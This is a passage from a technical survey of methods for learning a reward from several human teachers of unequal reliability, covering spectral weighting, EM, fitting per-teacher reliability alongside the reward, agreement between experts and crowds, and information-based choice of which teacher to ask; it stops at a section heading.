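If three teachers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. When b is 0, the covariances are 0.48 for the best two, 0.16 for the best and worst, and 0.12 for the other pair. We can recover the best teacher's accuracy from these covariances alone. Multiplying the two that involve the best teacher and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. With enough questions, three teachers are sufficient to find everyone's accuracy without any known answers.

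A larger crowd contains many such trios, and their estimates differ slightly because of random variation. The leading eigenvector of the full covariance table combines them. Each entry off the table's diagonal is the product of two teachers' values of 2π − 1, times a constant. When the whole table follows this pattern, its leading eigenvector is proportional to the list of those values. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the learner again has to assume that most teachers beat chance.

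Parisi and colleagues use the eigenvector's entries directly as voting weights. They show that this approximates the best rule when teachers are not much better than chance. But it undervalues excellent teachers. A teacher with 90% accuracy gets 4 times the weight of one with 60%, whereas the log-odds rule gives 5.4 times. One remedy is to refine the spectral answer with EM. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proves that, under mild conditions, a single round of EM from this starting point comes close to the best error rate that any method can guarantee.

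*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied Parisi's spectral weights to reward learning. The teachers were simulated Boltzmann choosers with β between 0.1 and 10, who also made slips and paid slightly less attention to the early part of each clip. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%. The researchers drew 100 crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 teachers) and had them compare clips of a simulated walking robot. Weighting the votes gave more accurate labels than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by up to 4 percentage points. The gain was largest where the teachers differed most in reliability. The weighted labels were also more accurate than the best individual teacher's in nearly all the crowds.

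Chhan and colleagues then trained robots on labels from two crowds of 15. They had picked one crowd because the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than the majority's, a gain at the top of the usual range. Robots trained on the spectral labels earned more reward than robots trained on the majority's labels in all three tasks, and in two tasks they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two kinds of labels were about equally accurate, and the choice between them made little difference. These results average six of ten runs, because Chhan and colleagues dropped the two best and two worst for each method. That reduces the influence of outliers but hides how often training went badly.

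The larger problem is cost, since every teacher had to label every pair. With 15 teachers, the money spent on one comparison could instead buy single answers to 15 comparisons. The experiments did not include that alternative, which the summarisation team usually chose. When each pair has only one answer, there are no covariances to calculate. The method also reduces the 15 answers to one verdict before the reward model is trained, so a vote of 8 to 7 counts the same as a unanimous one, although the margin carries information about the utility gap.

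### Fitting β and the reward together

With a reward model, the learner can score teachers who have never answered the same question. If other teachers' answers have roughly established how good two options are, the learner can judge a new teacher's choice between them even if nobody else has compared that pair. It does this by maximising the likelihood from the previous section over both the reward weights θ and the β's. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it can alternate between two steps, fitting the reward with the β's fixed and then fitting each teacher's β to that teacher's answers with the reward fixed. This accounts for the difficulty of each question because the predicted answer depends on the estimated reward gap between the options.

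As with a single teacher, no amount of data can determine the scale of the reward, because the answers depend only on the product βΔ. When teachers share a reward, a single scale factor remains undetermined for the whole group. The learner can still estimate the ratios between the teachers' β's and set the scale by convention, for example by setting one teacher's β to 1.

Measuring the ratios requires some overlap in what the teachers judge. The simplest case is a single pair that everyone answers many times. If P is the probability that a teacher picks the worse option, Freedman and colleagues estimate

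$$\hat\beta = \ln\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

If a teacher answers a pair wrongly with probability P, the estimate ln((1 − P)/P) is the log-odds of a right answer. It equals βΔ, where β is the teacher's reliability and Δ is the difference in reward between the two options. When teachers answer the same pair, Δ is the same for all of them and cancels in the ratio of their estimates. A teacher who is right 88% of the time has P = 0.12 and an estimate of 1.99, while one who is right 62% of the time has P = 0.38 and an estimate of 0.49, so the first teacher's β is about 4 times the second's. If they had answered different pairs, the same percentages could mean that they are equally reliable and that the difference in reward was about 4 times as large for the first teacher's pair.

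Freedman and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated teachers with β's of 0.01 and 1, rescaling the results so that the larger estimate was always 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.061 and call the procedure accurate, which seems generous because the square root of that error, about 0.25, is 25 times the weaker teacher's true β. The experiment shows that the estimator can tell a good teacher from one who is practically guessing, which is useful, but not that it can measure a low β. The estimator would also be hard to use on people, who tend to remember their earlier answer when they see the same pair again. It is better suited to teachers such as medical tests, and Freedman and colleagues apply it to COVID-19 tests, using published figures for how often each test detects an infection.

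In their work on dual active learning, Liu and colleagues fitted the β's and the reward together on real answers from PRISM. They sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and gave each group its own β for each topic. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group in the first topic.

One such constraint would have been enough. Imposing 14 assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on the first topic, a claim about people that may well be false. Suppose one group's true β on that topic is 2 and another's is 0.5. The learner will treat their answers alike, and the pooling distortions from the previous section will return for that topic. The other topics should be less affected because their β's are free to adjust, so the ratios between groups can still be about right. However, all topics share one θ, which the distortion on the first topic also affects. Setting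 a single group's β to 1 on a single topic, or setting the average of all the β's to 1, would have fixed the scale without assuming that any groups are equally reliable.

### Two recent methods for language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to language-model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). Each teacher gets a confusion matrix with three possible answers: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. EM estimates the matrices and the probable right answer for each pair. The method drops pairs classified as ties and trains the model on the rest by direct preference optimisation or a similar technique, giving more weight to pairs on which the reliable teachers agree. In the main version, an evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one.

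Huang and colleagues used two public datasets. One of them, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified teachers. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on it, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test against an older GPT-4 model, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain came from the re-estimated labels, and without them the model did about as well as with ordinary training. Results with other models and training techniques were mostly positive but uneven, ranging from a gain of 7 points to a loss of about 1.

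It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing whom to trust. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no record of who gave each answer, so Huang and colleagues treated the six positions in the list of answers as six teachers for 11,824 pairs. The positions' estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, so their order is probably not random. But a position may contain the answers of many people, and the length-corrected win rate still rose by 3.0 points, slightly more than with real identities. The method also increased the share of pairs classified as ties, and so removed, from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from discarding doubtful pairs. Huang and colleagues found that dropping the pairs on which teachers had reported low confidence helped less, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Shuffling the teachers' identities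 in MultiPref and running the method again would be a better test.

A method from June 2026 deals with a different kind of inequality between teachers. When people rate answers from 0 to 100, some give high marks to nearly everything and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits two numbers for each rater: an offset for how generous they are, and a slope for how much their rating rises when the reward model's score goes up by one. With few ratings these estimates are very noisy, so PEBS moves each of them towards the group's average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

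$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

and the group's average gets the rest. Here τ² is the variance between raters and V is the variance due to the rater's limited data, which shrinks as they rate more answers. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the individual and the group. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Raj tested it on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings that the method had not seen:

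| How the learner translates scores into ratings | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.5 |
| Separate slope and offset for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate, with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with treating all raters alike, though predictions got worse for 28% of them. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

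In a comparison, a rater's generosity raises the ratings of both options equally and cancels out. A positive slope doesn't change which option is rated higher either, so PEBS left the reward model's accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3%. On MultiPref, where people gave ordered preferences instead of numerical scores, the gain was only 0.5%. PEBS is therefore mainly a correction for rating scales. But the same kind of shrinkage could be useful for β, where, like the imaginary answers in the gold-question example, it would prevent a short lucky streak from giving a teacher enormous weight.

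### How many answers a teacher needs to give

The number of answers needed depends mostly on how fine a distinction the learner has to make. If we know which answers are right and want two teachers' scores to differ by two standard errors, we need about 15 answers from each to separate a teacher who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. We need about 180 from each to separate 70% from 60%. Estimating the ratio of two teachers' β's is harder still. For teachers who are right 88% and 62% of the time when comparing the same pair of options, the ratio is about 4, and its estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.9 after 400 answers from each.

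Estimating reliability takes more questions when there is no answer key. The covariances in the spectral method have a standard error of roughly 1/√S, where S is the number of questions that both teachers answered. With 100 shared questions the standard error is 0.1, almost as large as the covariance of 0.12 we expect for teachers with accuracies of 80% and 60%. A larger crowd helps, because the eigenvector averages over many pairs of teachers. Dawid and Skene's method also has difficulty with short records. The lowest reliability scores that Huang and colleagues found in MultiPref, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had answered very few questions, so those scores are weak evidence of how good these people were.

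Shrinkage considerably reduces the number of ratings needed from each rater, at least for rating scales. Raj found that PEBS beat a single adjustment for everyone once each rater had given five ratings, whereas separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings, PEBS was worse than treating everyone alike. These thresholds probably don't apply to estimating β, because a rating on a 100-point scale contains more information than a choice between two options, and generosity is easier to measure than reliability.

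Real datasets are small by these standards. PRISM yields about 42,000 comparisons from 1,500 people, or 28 each, which is enough to identify the very good and very bad raters but not to rank those in between. If β also varies across 22 topics, there is only about one comparison per person for each topic. Liu and colleagues sorted people into 14 groups to get about 110 training comparisons for each β, but each β then describes a group's average member, which may hide most of the differences that matter. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted how PRISM raters use the scale. Only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in generosity.

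## When expertise depends on the question

If we fit a single β to a lawyer who knows no chemistry, we would model the lawyer as a mediocre judge of both subjects. Suppose the lawyer's β is 4 on legal questions and 0.5 on chemistry, the same values as the two teachers we pooled earlier. With equal numbers of legal and chemistry questions, all with a gap of 1, the single β would be 1.4. The legal answers would then get about a third of the weight they should, and the chemistry answers nearly three times as much as they should. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that most work on unequal teachers is restricted by the assumption that each person's β stays fixed across contexts.

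### Expertise as a function of the comparison

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replace each teacher's β with a function of the query, meaning the pair of options that the teacher has to compare. For options A and B, the teacher picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A,B)\,\Delta}}$$

The learner doesn't know these functions. The expertise problem is to choose teachers and queries so that the system still does well on the true reward.

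To simulate it, Daniels-Koch and Freedman give each teacher a domain of expertise shaped like a bell curve, or Gaussian. The options are short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, and a function g summarises each clip in one or more numbers. A teacher's β is then

$$\beta(A,B) = a\,e^{-\lVert b\,([g(A),\,g(B)]-c)\rVert^2}$$

where c is the centre of the domain, b sets how quickly expertise fades away from it, and a is the highest β the teacher reaches, which they set to 1.

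Because the formula uses both clips at once, some comparisons fall outside every teacher's domain. Suppose g places every clip on a scale from 0 to 3, and four teachers have their centres where both clips are at 0, both at 1, both at 2 and both at 3. With a and b equal to 1, one teacher has a β of 1 for two clips at position 1. For a clip at 0 and a clip at 3, the highest β among the four teachers is e^(−5), or about 0.007. If one of those clips is better by five units, the best teacher picks it 50.8% of the time, whereas a teacher with a β of 1 would pick it 99.3% of the time. Each clip is at the centre of some teacher's expertise, but no teacher can reliably compare the two. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call this an inter-domain query.

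I don't expect people to follow this formula closely. A robot that falls over and a robot that walks are easy to compare because they are so different, but under the formula, the distance between two clips is a cause of error. With chatbots, both answers respond to the same prompt and usually belong to the same subject. The nearest equivalent to two distant clips is probably a question that spans two fields, such as whether a drug's side effects give a patient grounds to sue.

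### What perfect knowledge of expertise is worth

Daniels-Koch and Freedman ran their experiment with PEBBLE, then a leading algorithm for learning from comparisons. Four synthetic teachers answered queries on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. In the baseline, a randomly chosen teacher answered each query. In the other versions, each query went to the teacher with the highest β for that query.

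They also varied how the algorithm chose queries. Disagreement sampling favours pairs of clips for which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards. Similarity sampling favours pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one teacher's domain. The hybrid method favours pairs that score well on both criteria. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs, on tasks where the maximum is 1,000.

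| Who answers | How the algorithm chooses queries | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The improvement on the walker is large and, at nearly seven times its standard error, very unlikely to be luck. On the cartpole it is only 1.7 times its standard error, so with five runs it could plausibly be luck. The differences between the ways of choosing queries are too small to interpret, except possibly for similarity sampling on the cartpole. Similarity sampling helped early in training there and then fell behind, perhaps because similar clips have similar rewards and so provide little information to the learner.

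All of these gains depend on giving the algorithm every teacher's true β on every query, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede would be impossible with people. The results are therefore estimates of how much perfect knowledge of expertise would help on two simple tasks, with domains that the researchers defined themselves. A learner that had to discover the domains would get only part of the benefit. Daniels-Koch and Freedman propose inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers vary across similar queries, or training a neural network to predict it alongside the reward model, but they report that their first attempts suggested the problem is hard.

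### Learning where a teacher is reliable

If β can take any value on any pair, no amount of data can distinguish an unreliable teacher from a small difference in reward, so every workable method has to limit how β can vary.

The simplest way to limit how β varies is to sort questions into topics and keep β constant within each topic, as Liu and colleagues do in their work on dual active learning. β can then change only at the boundaries between topics. A tax lawyer gets the same β on tax and on divorce if both count as law, and a small change in how the developer draws the topics can change the weight of an answer.

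The learner also needs an assumption that links the topics. If every teacher were half as reliable on chemistry, their judgments would look the same as if the chemistry answers were half as far apart in reward. Liu and colleagues can separate these cases because they assume that one set of reward weights, θ, applies to every topic. If people value different features in chemistry answers than in legal ones, the learner will wrongly attribute some of that difference to the teachers' reliability, the β's.

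Their theory assumes the β's are known. In the experiments, they fitted the β's on PRISM and then compared ways of choosing questions and teachers, so we can't tell from the results whether a β for each topic predicts people's answers better than one β for each teacher.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace the table of β's with a formula:

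$$\beta(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma\cdot\psi(x)$$

Here x is a list of facts about the context of an answer, ψ turns them into numbers, and γ holds the weights the learner has to find. The researchers fix ψ₀, a part of β, in advance, which sets the scale of the rewards. β can also be negative, for someone who tends to pick the worse option.

In principle x could include the subject of the question, but in the experiment it held only facts about the teacher, such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models, so β varied between people but not between questions. This lets the learner guess the reliability of someone who has never answered before. But it can't give the lawyer who knows no chemistry a different β for chemistry questions than for legal ones.

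The learner fits θ and γ by alternating gradient descent. It takes a small step in θ with γ fixed, then a small step in γ with θ fixed, and repeats. The step in θ is the weighted update from before, with β(x) in place of a fixed β. To the step in γ, one answer contributes

$$(y-\mu)(\theta\cdot z)\,\psi(x)$$

Here y − μ is again the surprise in the teacher's answer, and θ·z is the estimated gap. Their product is positive when the teacher picks the option with the higher estimated reward and negative when they pick the other. If people over 55 pick the option with the higher estimated reward more often than the learner predicted, the weight on being over 55 rises.

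The likelihood is well behaved in θ alone and in γ alone, but not necessarily in both together, so the procedure can settle on the wrong values. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, that people and questions are varied enough, and that errors in θ and γ interact only weakly. Under these conditions, after enough rounds, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

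They also derive a confidence interval for the reward of any answer. If r̂ is the estimated reward and φ the answer's features, the 95% interval is

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S^2\phi}{n}}$$

The matrix S² measures the uncertainty in θ, including the extra uncertainty from estimating β at the same time. In simulations with three reward weights and two reliability weights, the intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time. The PRISM model, with 2,048 reward weights, was a much harder case.

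On PRISM, the fitted β rose with age. Compared with the baseline group, it was 0.19 higher for people aged 35 to 44 and 0.28 higher for those aged 55 to 64. It was also 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, but only 0.01 higher for people fluent in English. Liu, Lu and Sun report very narrow intervals around these numbers, such as 0.277 to 0.289 for people aged 55 to 64.

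I doubt we know them nearly that well. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they come from 1,500 people, and many of one person's comparisons reuse the same few ratings. More answers from the same 55-year-olds tell us little about other 55-year-olds. A high β here also means only that a group's answers follow the reward fitted to everyone's answers, which can reflect common tastes as well as good judgement.

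The last test compared two rules for choosing among a language model's answers to 805 prompts. The cautious rule picked the answer whose interval had the highest lower end, and the ordinary rule picked the answer with the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers. The cautious rule's answers scored higher in 17 of 20 settings, but in its simplest form the gain was only 0.7% to 2.2%. This is modest evidence for being cautious about uncertain scores, but because both rules used the same fitted reward, it gives no evidence that modelling people's reliability helped.

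### Specialists and crowds

These models leave open how much real specialists differ from everyone else. Most of the evidence concerns agreement, which researchers usually correct for the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, for instance, is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

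In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They compared these ratings with those of crowdworkers on 21 qualities. Median agreement, measured by a κ that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Training one group of crowdworkers for an hour did not bring them up to the experts' level, and neither did averaging several crowdworkers' ratings.

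The experts' agreement with one another depended heavily on the question. Their median κ was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, which a reader can check by looking for questions, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Since the experts and the conversations were the same, this fairly directly supports letting β depend on the question.

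Experts and crowdworkers differ even more when they rate summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison in which the two groups' average ratings had a correlation close to zero. Yet the crowdworkers agreed with one another more than the experts did in their first round, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.49 against 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 in a second round. A learner that scored teachers by their agreement after the first round would have trusted the crowd at least as much as the experts. The crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar marks on every quality, so a shared overall impression may explain much of their agreement. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the same failure to separate criteria. On factual consistency, the crowd's alpha with the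 experts was −0.35, worse than chance, while a language model reached 0.65.

Language models may therefore be better stand-ins for specialists than crowdworkers are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 research papers and found that a panel of language models matched the original human coders more closely than crowdworkers did in 11 of them. Kumar and colleagues found a median agreement (κ) of 0.60 between a language model and the experts, about the same as among the experts.

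All these results take the experts as the standard. Kumar and colleagues also compared the crowd's and experts' ratings with those of the people who had sought support. The crowd agreed with the support-seekers more than the experts did on six of the nine qualities with such data. The median κ was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. They warn that crowdworkers and support-seekers may both simply rate generously, which would make their ratings look alike. But if the reward is meant to capture how supported a person feels, the experts were not obviously the better teachers.

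### What a credential predicts

Physicians' agreement with one another ranges from good to very poor. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was correct (mean κ = 0.61), but they barely agreed on how difficult the questions were (alpha = 0.21). A developer who wants β to fall on difficult questions therefore can't rely on one specialist to identify them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a κ of only 0.47 between two independent clinicians who judged 50 answers, although one of them agreed with the paper's author on 47 of the 50.

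The weakest agreement comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 chatbot answers to people in distress. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. This share, called the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 9% to 30% across the eight separate qualities they rated. They disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on answers about attention disorders.

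This measure probably exaggerates the problem for a learner that uses comparisons, because it counts a strict rater and a lenient rater as disagreeing even if they rank the answers identically. But differences in strictness can't explain all the disagreement. When rating whether each answer made the chatbot's limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. That psychiatrist would have had to call most comparisons on this quality a tie, while a colleague gave the same answers a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews, the three psychiatrists described different clinical priorities, which more training with the rubric would probably not have removed.

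Other specialists agree much more with one another. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts used a rubric to rate diagnoses and prescriptions, with ICCs between 0.75 and 0.94. Those ICCs are for the average of the five ratings, which is always more reliable than a single rating. The equivalent range for a single rater is roughly 0.37 to 0.76, still well above the psychiatrists' agreement. The experts agreed most on diagnosis and least on instructions for taking the medicine. Agreement was lower in *MedSkillAudit* (2026), which reports an ICC of 0.30 between two experts who scored software tools for medical research without first calibrating their scales. They put a tool in the same rank only 37% of the time.

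So a professional title is weak evidence of a high β until we know the task. It seems to matter most when the profession has a settled way of checking the judgement, and little when experts have to weigh several goods against each other.

### Whether experts know where their expertise ends

A simpler way to learn about a teacher's domain is to ask. In a test reported in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One physician, a gastroenterologist, called 22 of the pairs comparable, mostly in cases outside that specialty. The physicians agreed much more often on the other 19. Some of that increase is automatic, because a verdict of "comparable" counts as disagreement with anyone who states a preference. Still, the gastroenterologist's abstentions showed where the specialty ended without any statistical model, and a forced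 choice would have replaced them with noise.

Research judgement has less clear boundaries. For the benchmark *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each of 135 research proposals written by a language model and reported their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

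Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. This is a stricter test than the summarisation team's, which found about 95% agreement among people who had just talked to each other. Discussion alone did not help, with agreement at 49%. Agreement was 59% with strong confidence alone, and 68% when judgements were both strongly confident and made after discussion. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than ten points either way.

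For the final benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues kept strongly confident judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%, based on drawing a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checking which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because the benchmark pairs were chosen for being clear, neither figure is much evidence of how reliable these researchers are on a typical pair. The best language model tested in August, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, even though language models had come close to expert agreement on empathy.

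Baig and colleagues also used a language model to help classify the causes of disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know of relevant earlier work. Different expectations about how well a technique would work, or how future AI systems would behave, accounted for 23%. Another 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. They recommend keeping researchers to narrower areas of expertise in future. That should help with the missed earlier work and perhaps with the expectations about techniques, but specialists in the same area can still misread a proposal or disagree about which problems are worth solving.

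## Choosing which teacher to ask, and about what

If a learner knows how reliable its teachers are, the obvious policy is to send each question to the best one available. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes two versions of this policy. In one, the learner picks a question, ranks the teachers by their expected performance on it, and asks those at the top. In the other, it scores every pairing of a question with a teacher, often by multiplying the question's usefulness by the teacher's expected performance. In both versions, a more accurate answer counts as a more useful one.

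Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that always asking the teacher with the highest β is often a mistake. In their simulations, a learner that sometimes asked other teachers learned the reward more accurately.

### What mistakes reveal

If option A is worth slightly more than option B, a teacher who never errs picks A every time, just as they would if A were worth far more. A teacher who sometimes confuses options of similar value usually picks A but occasionally picks B, and the occasional B shows that the gap is small.

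Fisher information puts a number on this. It measures how much one answer should narrow down an unknown quantity: after n answers carrying information I each, the best estimate has a variance of about 1/(nI). Here the unknown quantity is the utility gap Δ, and the teacher picks the better option with probability μ = σ(βΔ). If the gap grows slightly, μ grows at a rate of βμ(1−μ). But the learner sees only individual answers, and their variance is μ(1−μ). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives

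$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

A higher β increases the first factor, because the teacher's choices respond more sharply to the gap. It also pushes μ towards 1, and the second factor then shrinks towards zero. For a gap of 1, the two effects balance at a β of about 2.4:

| β | Right when the gap is 1 | Right when the gap is 2 | Information about a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 0.06 |
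| 1 | 73% | 88% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 99% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 0.005 |

The teacher with β = 10 makes one mistake in about 22,000 answers when the gap is 1, so the learner can almost never tell that gap from a larger one. About 57 answers from a teacher with β = 2.4 are enough to measure the same gap with a standard error of 0.2.

For any other gap, information again peaks where βΔ is about 2.4, so the best teacher for measuring a gap is one who gets that comparison wrong about 8% of the time. With the two teachers from earlier, whose β's are 4 and 0.5, the better teacher's answer carries almost five times as much information as the weaker teacher's at a gap of 1. Their answers are equally informative at a gap of about 1.4, and at a gap of 3 the weaker teacher's answer carries nearly 400 times as much information.

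A learner that doesn't yet know which of two options is better should prefer a reliable teacher. Suppose it thinks A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B. One answer from a reliable teacher (β = 10) leaves almost no doubt about which is better, while one from a less reliable teacher (β = 1) only shifts the odds to 2.7 to 1. But if the learner already knows that A is better and wants to know whether the gap is 1 or 3, the less reliable teacher's answers are more informative. The teacher with β = 10 will almost always pick A in either case, while the teacher with β = 1 will pick A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3.

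### Choosing a teacher one answer at a time

Barnett and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. The learner knows every teacher's β and keeps a belief about the reward, which assigns a probability to each possible set of reward weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw two options at random.
2. For each teacher, work out how likely each of the two answers is, and what the belief would become after each.
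3. Calculate the expected error of both new beliefs, and average them according to how likely the answers are.
4. Ask the teacher with the lowest average, and update the belief by Bayes' rule.

The value of information of a teacher's answer is the expected reduction in the learner's error from asking that teacher. The learner can calculate this before it hears the answer. It stops asking once its belief is concentrated enough.

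Barnett and colleagues tried two measures of error: the mean squared distance between the weights the learner believes in and the true ones, and log loss, which penalises a belief that gives the true weights a low probability. They rejected the measure earlier researchers had used to choose questions, how much of the current belief an answer rules out, because a higher β always rules out more. That measure would favour the most rational teacher whether or not the belief ended up closer to the truth.

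They also prove that the belief converges to the true weights if the learner asks enough random questions of teachers who each have a positive, finite β. The proof doesn't cover error-free teachers, because their answers depend only on which option is better.

In the experiment, the learner had to work out how much a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options mattered. Cleanliness and spiciness ranged from 1 to 10, and each feature's weight lay between −10 and 10. There were 21 simulated teachers, with β's evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The learner asked 100 questions, and Barnett and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with new weights. Their algorithm did better than always asking the teacher with the highest β, always asking one with β = 1, or asking a random teacher. It mostly chose teachers with high β's at first and lower ones later, as one would expect if it was settling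 the direction of the gaps before their size.

The restaurants were an unusually favourable setting for less rational teachers. With these ranges, the gap between two random restaurants is typically about 30 units. A teacher with β = 1 would misjudge such a pair about once in ten trillion answers, and one with β = 0.2 about once in 400. Nearly all the simulated teachers therefore made too few mistakes for their answers to reveal the size of a typical gap.

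Real teachers are rarely right 92% of the time, the level at which an answer is most informative about the size of the gap. In the summarisation project, teachers were right about 83% of the time if every disagreement was somebody's error. Below 92%, a more reliable teacher is also more informative about the gap, so asking the most reliable teacher is usually the right policy for hard comparisons. Above 92%, answers become less informative as reliability rises, and teachers who are right 83% and 97% of the time on the same pair tell the learner almost equally much about the gap.

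### Mistakes that say nothing about the gap

The argument also depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows, but some mistakes don't. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, includes simulated teachers whose answers it flips with a fixed probability, however obvious the question. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts such a teacher with a Boltzmann one and points out that these flips produce answers that no reward function can explain. If a teacher is wrong 10% of the time whether the gap is 1 or 100, the learner can find out which option is better but not by how much.

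People probably make both kinds of mistake. If a Boltzmann teacher also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the most information one answer can carry about a gap of 1 falls from 0.44 to 0.27. If teachers differ only in how often they answer at random, the one who does so least is always the best to ask, because random answers only make a teacher less informative.

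*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons from a Boltzmann teacher determine the reward more fully than error-free comparisons do. It adds that this result depends on the exact form of the noise and does not hold for many other kinds of noise.

People may also overlook large differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood. People split almost evenly in both cases, so a learner that treats every even split as a small difference in quality will barely penalize the falsehood.

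Xing gives an example in which a single Boltzmann model ranks the wrong answer first even though the majority is right about every pair. Suppose three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0. People choose the best answer over each of the others 60% of the time, but choose the middle one over the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. A model fitted to these choices ranks the middle answer first, because the 60% rate makes the best answer look only slightly better than the worst, while the 88% rate makes the middle one look much better than the worst.

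Xing proves that a learner cannot tell a small gap between the options from a lack of attention using answers alone, unless it assumes something more about one or the other. Choosing better questions doesn't help if people don't look at them more closely. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, Xing also found more cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce. Either uneven attention or differences in taste would explain them.

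A teacher who errs because they can't see a flaw is therefore a poor guide to how much the flaw matters. A teacher who can see it may pick the better option so consistently that their choices don't show exactly how much better it is, but they will at least show which option is better.

### When the size of the gap matters

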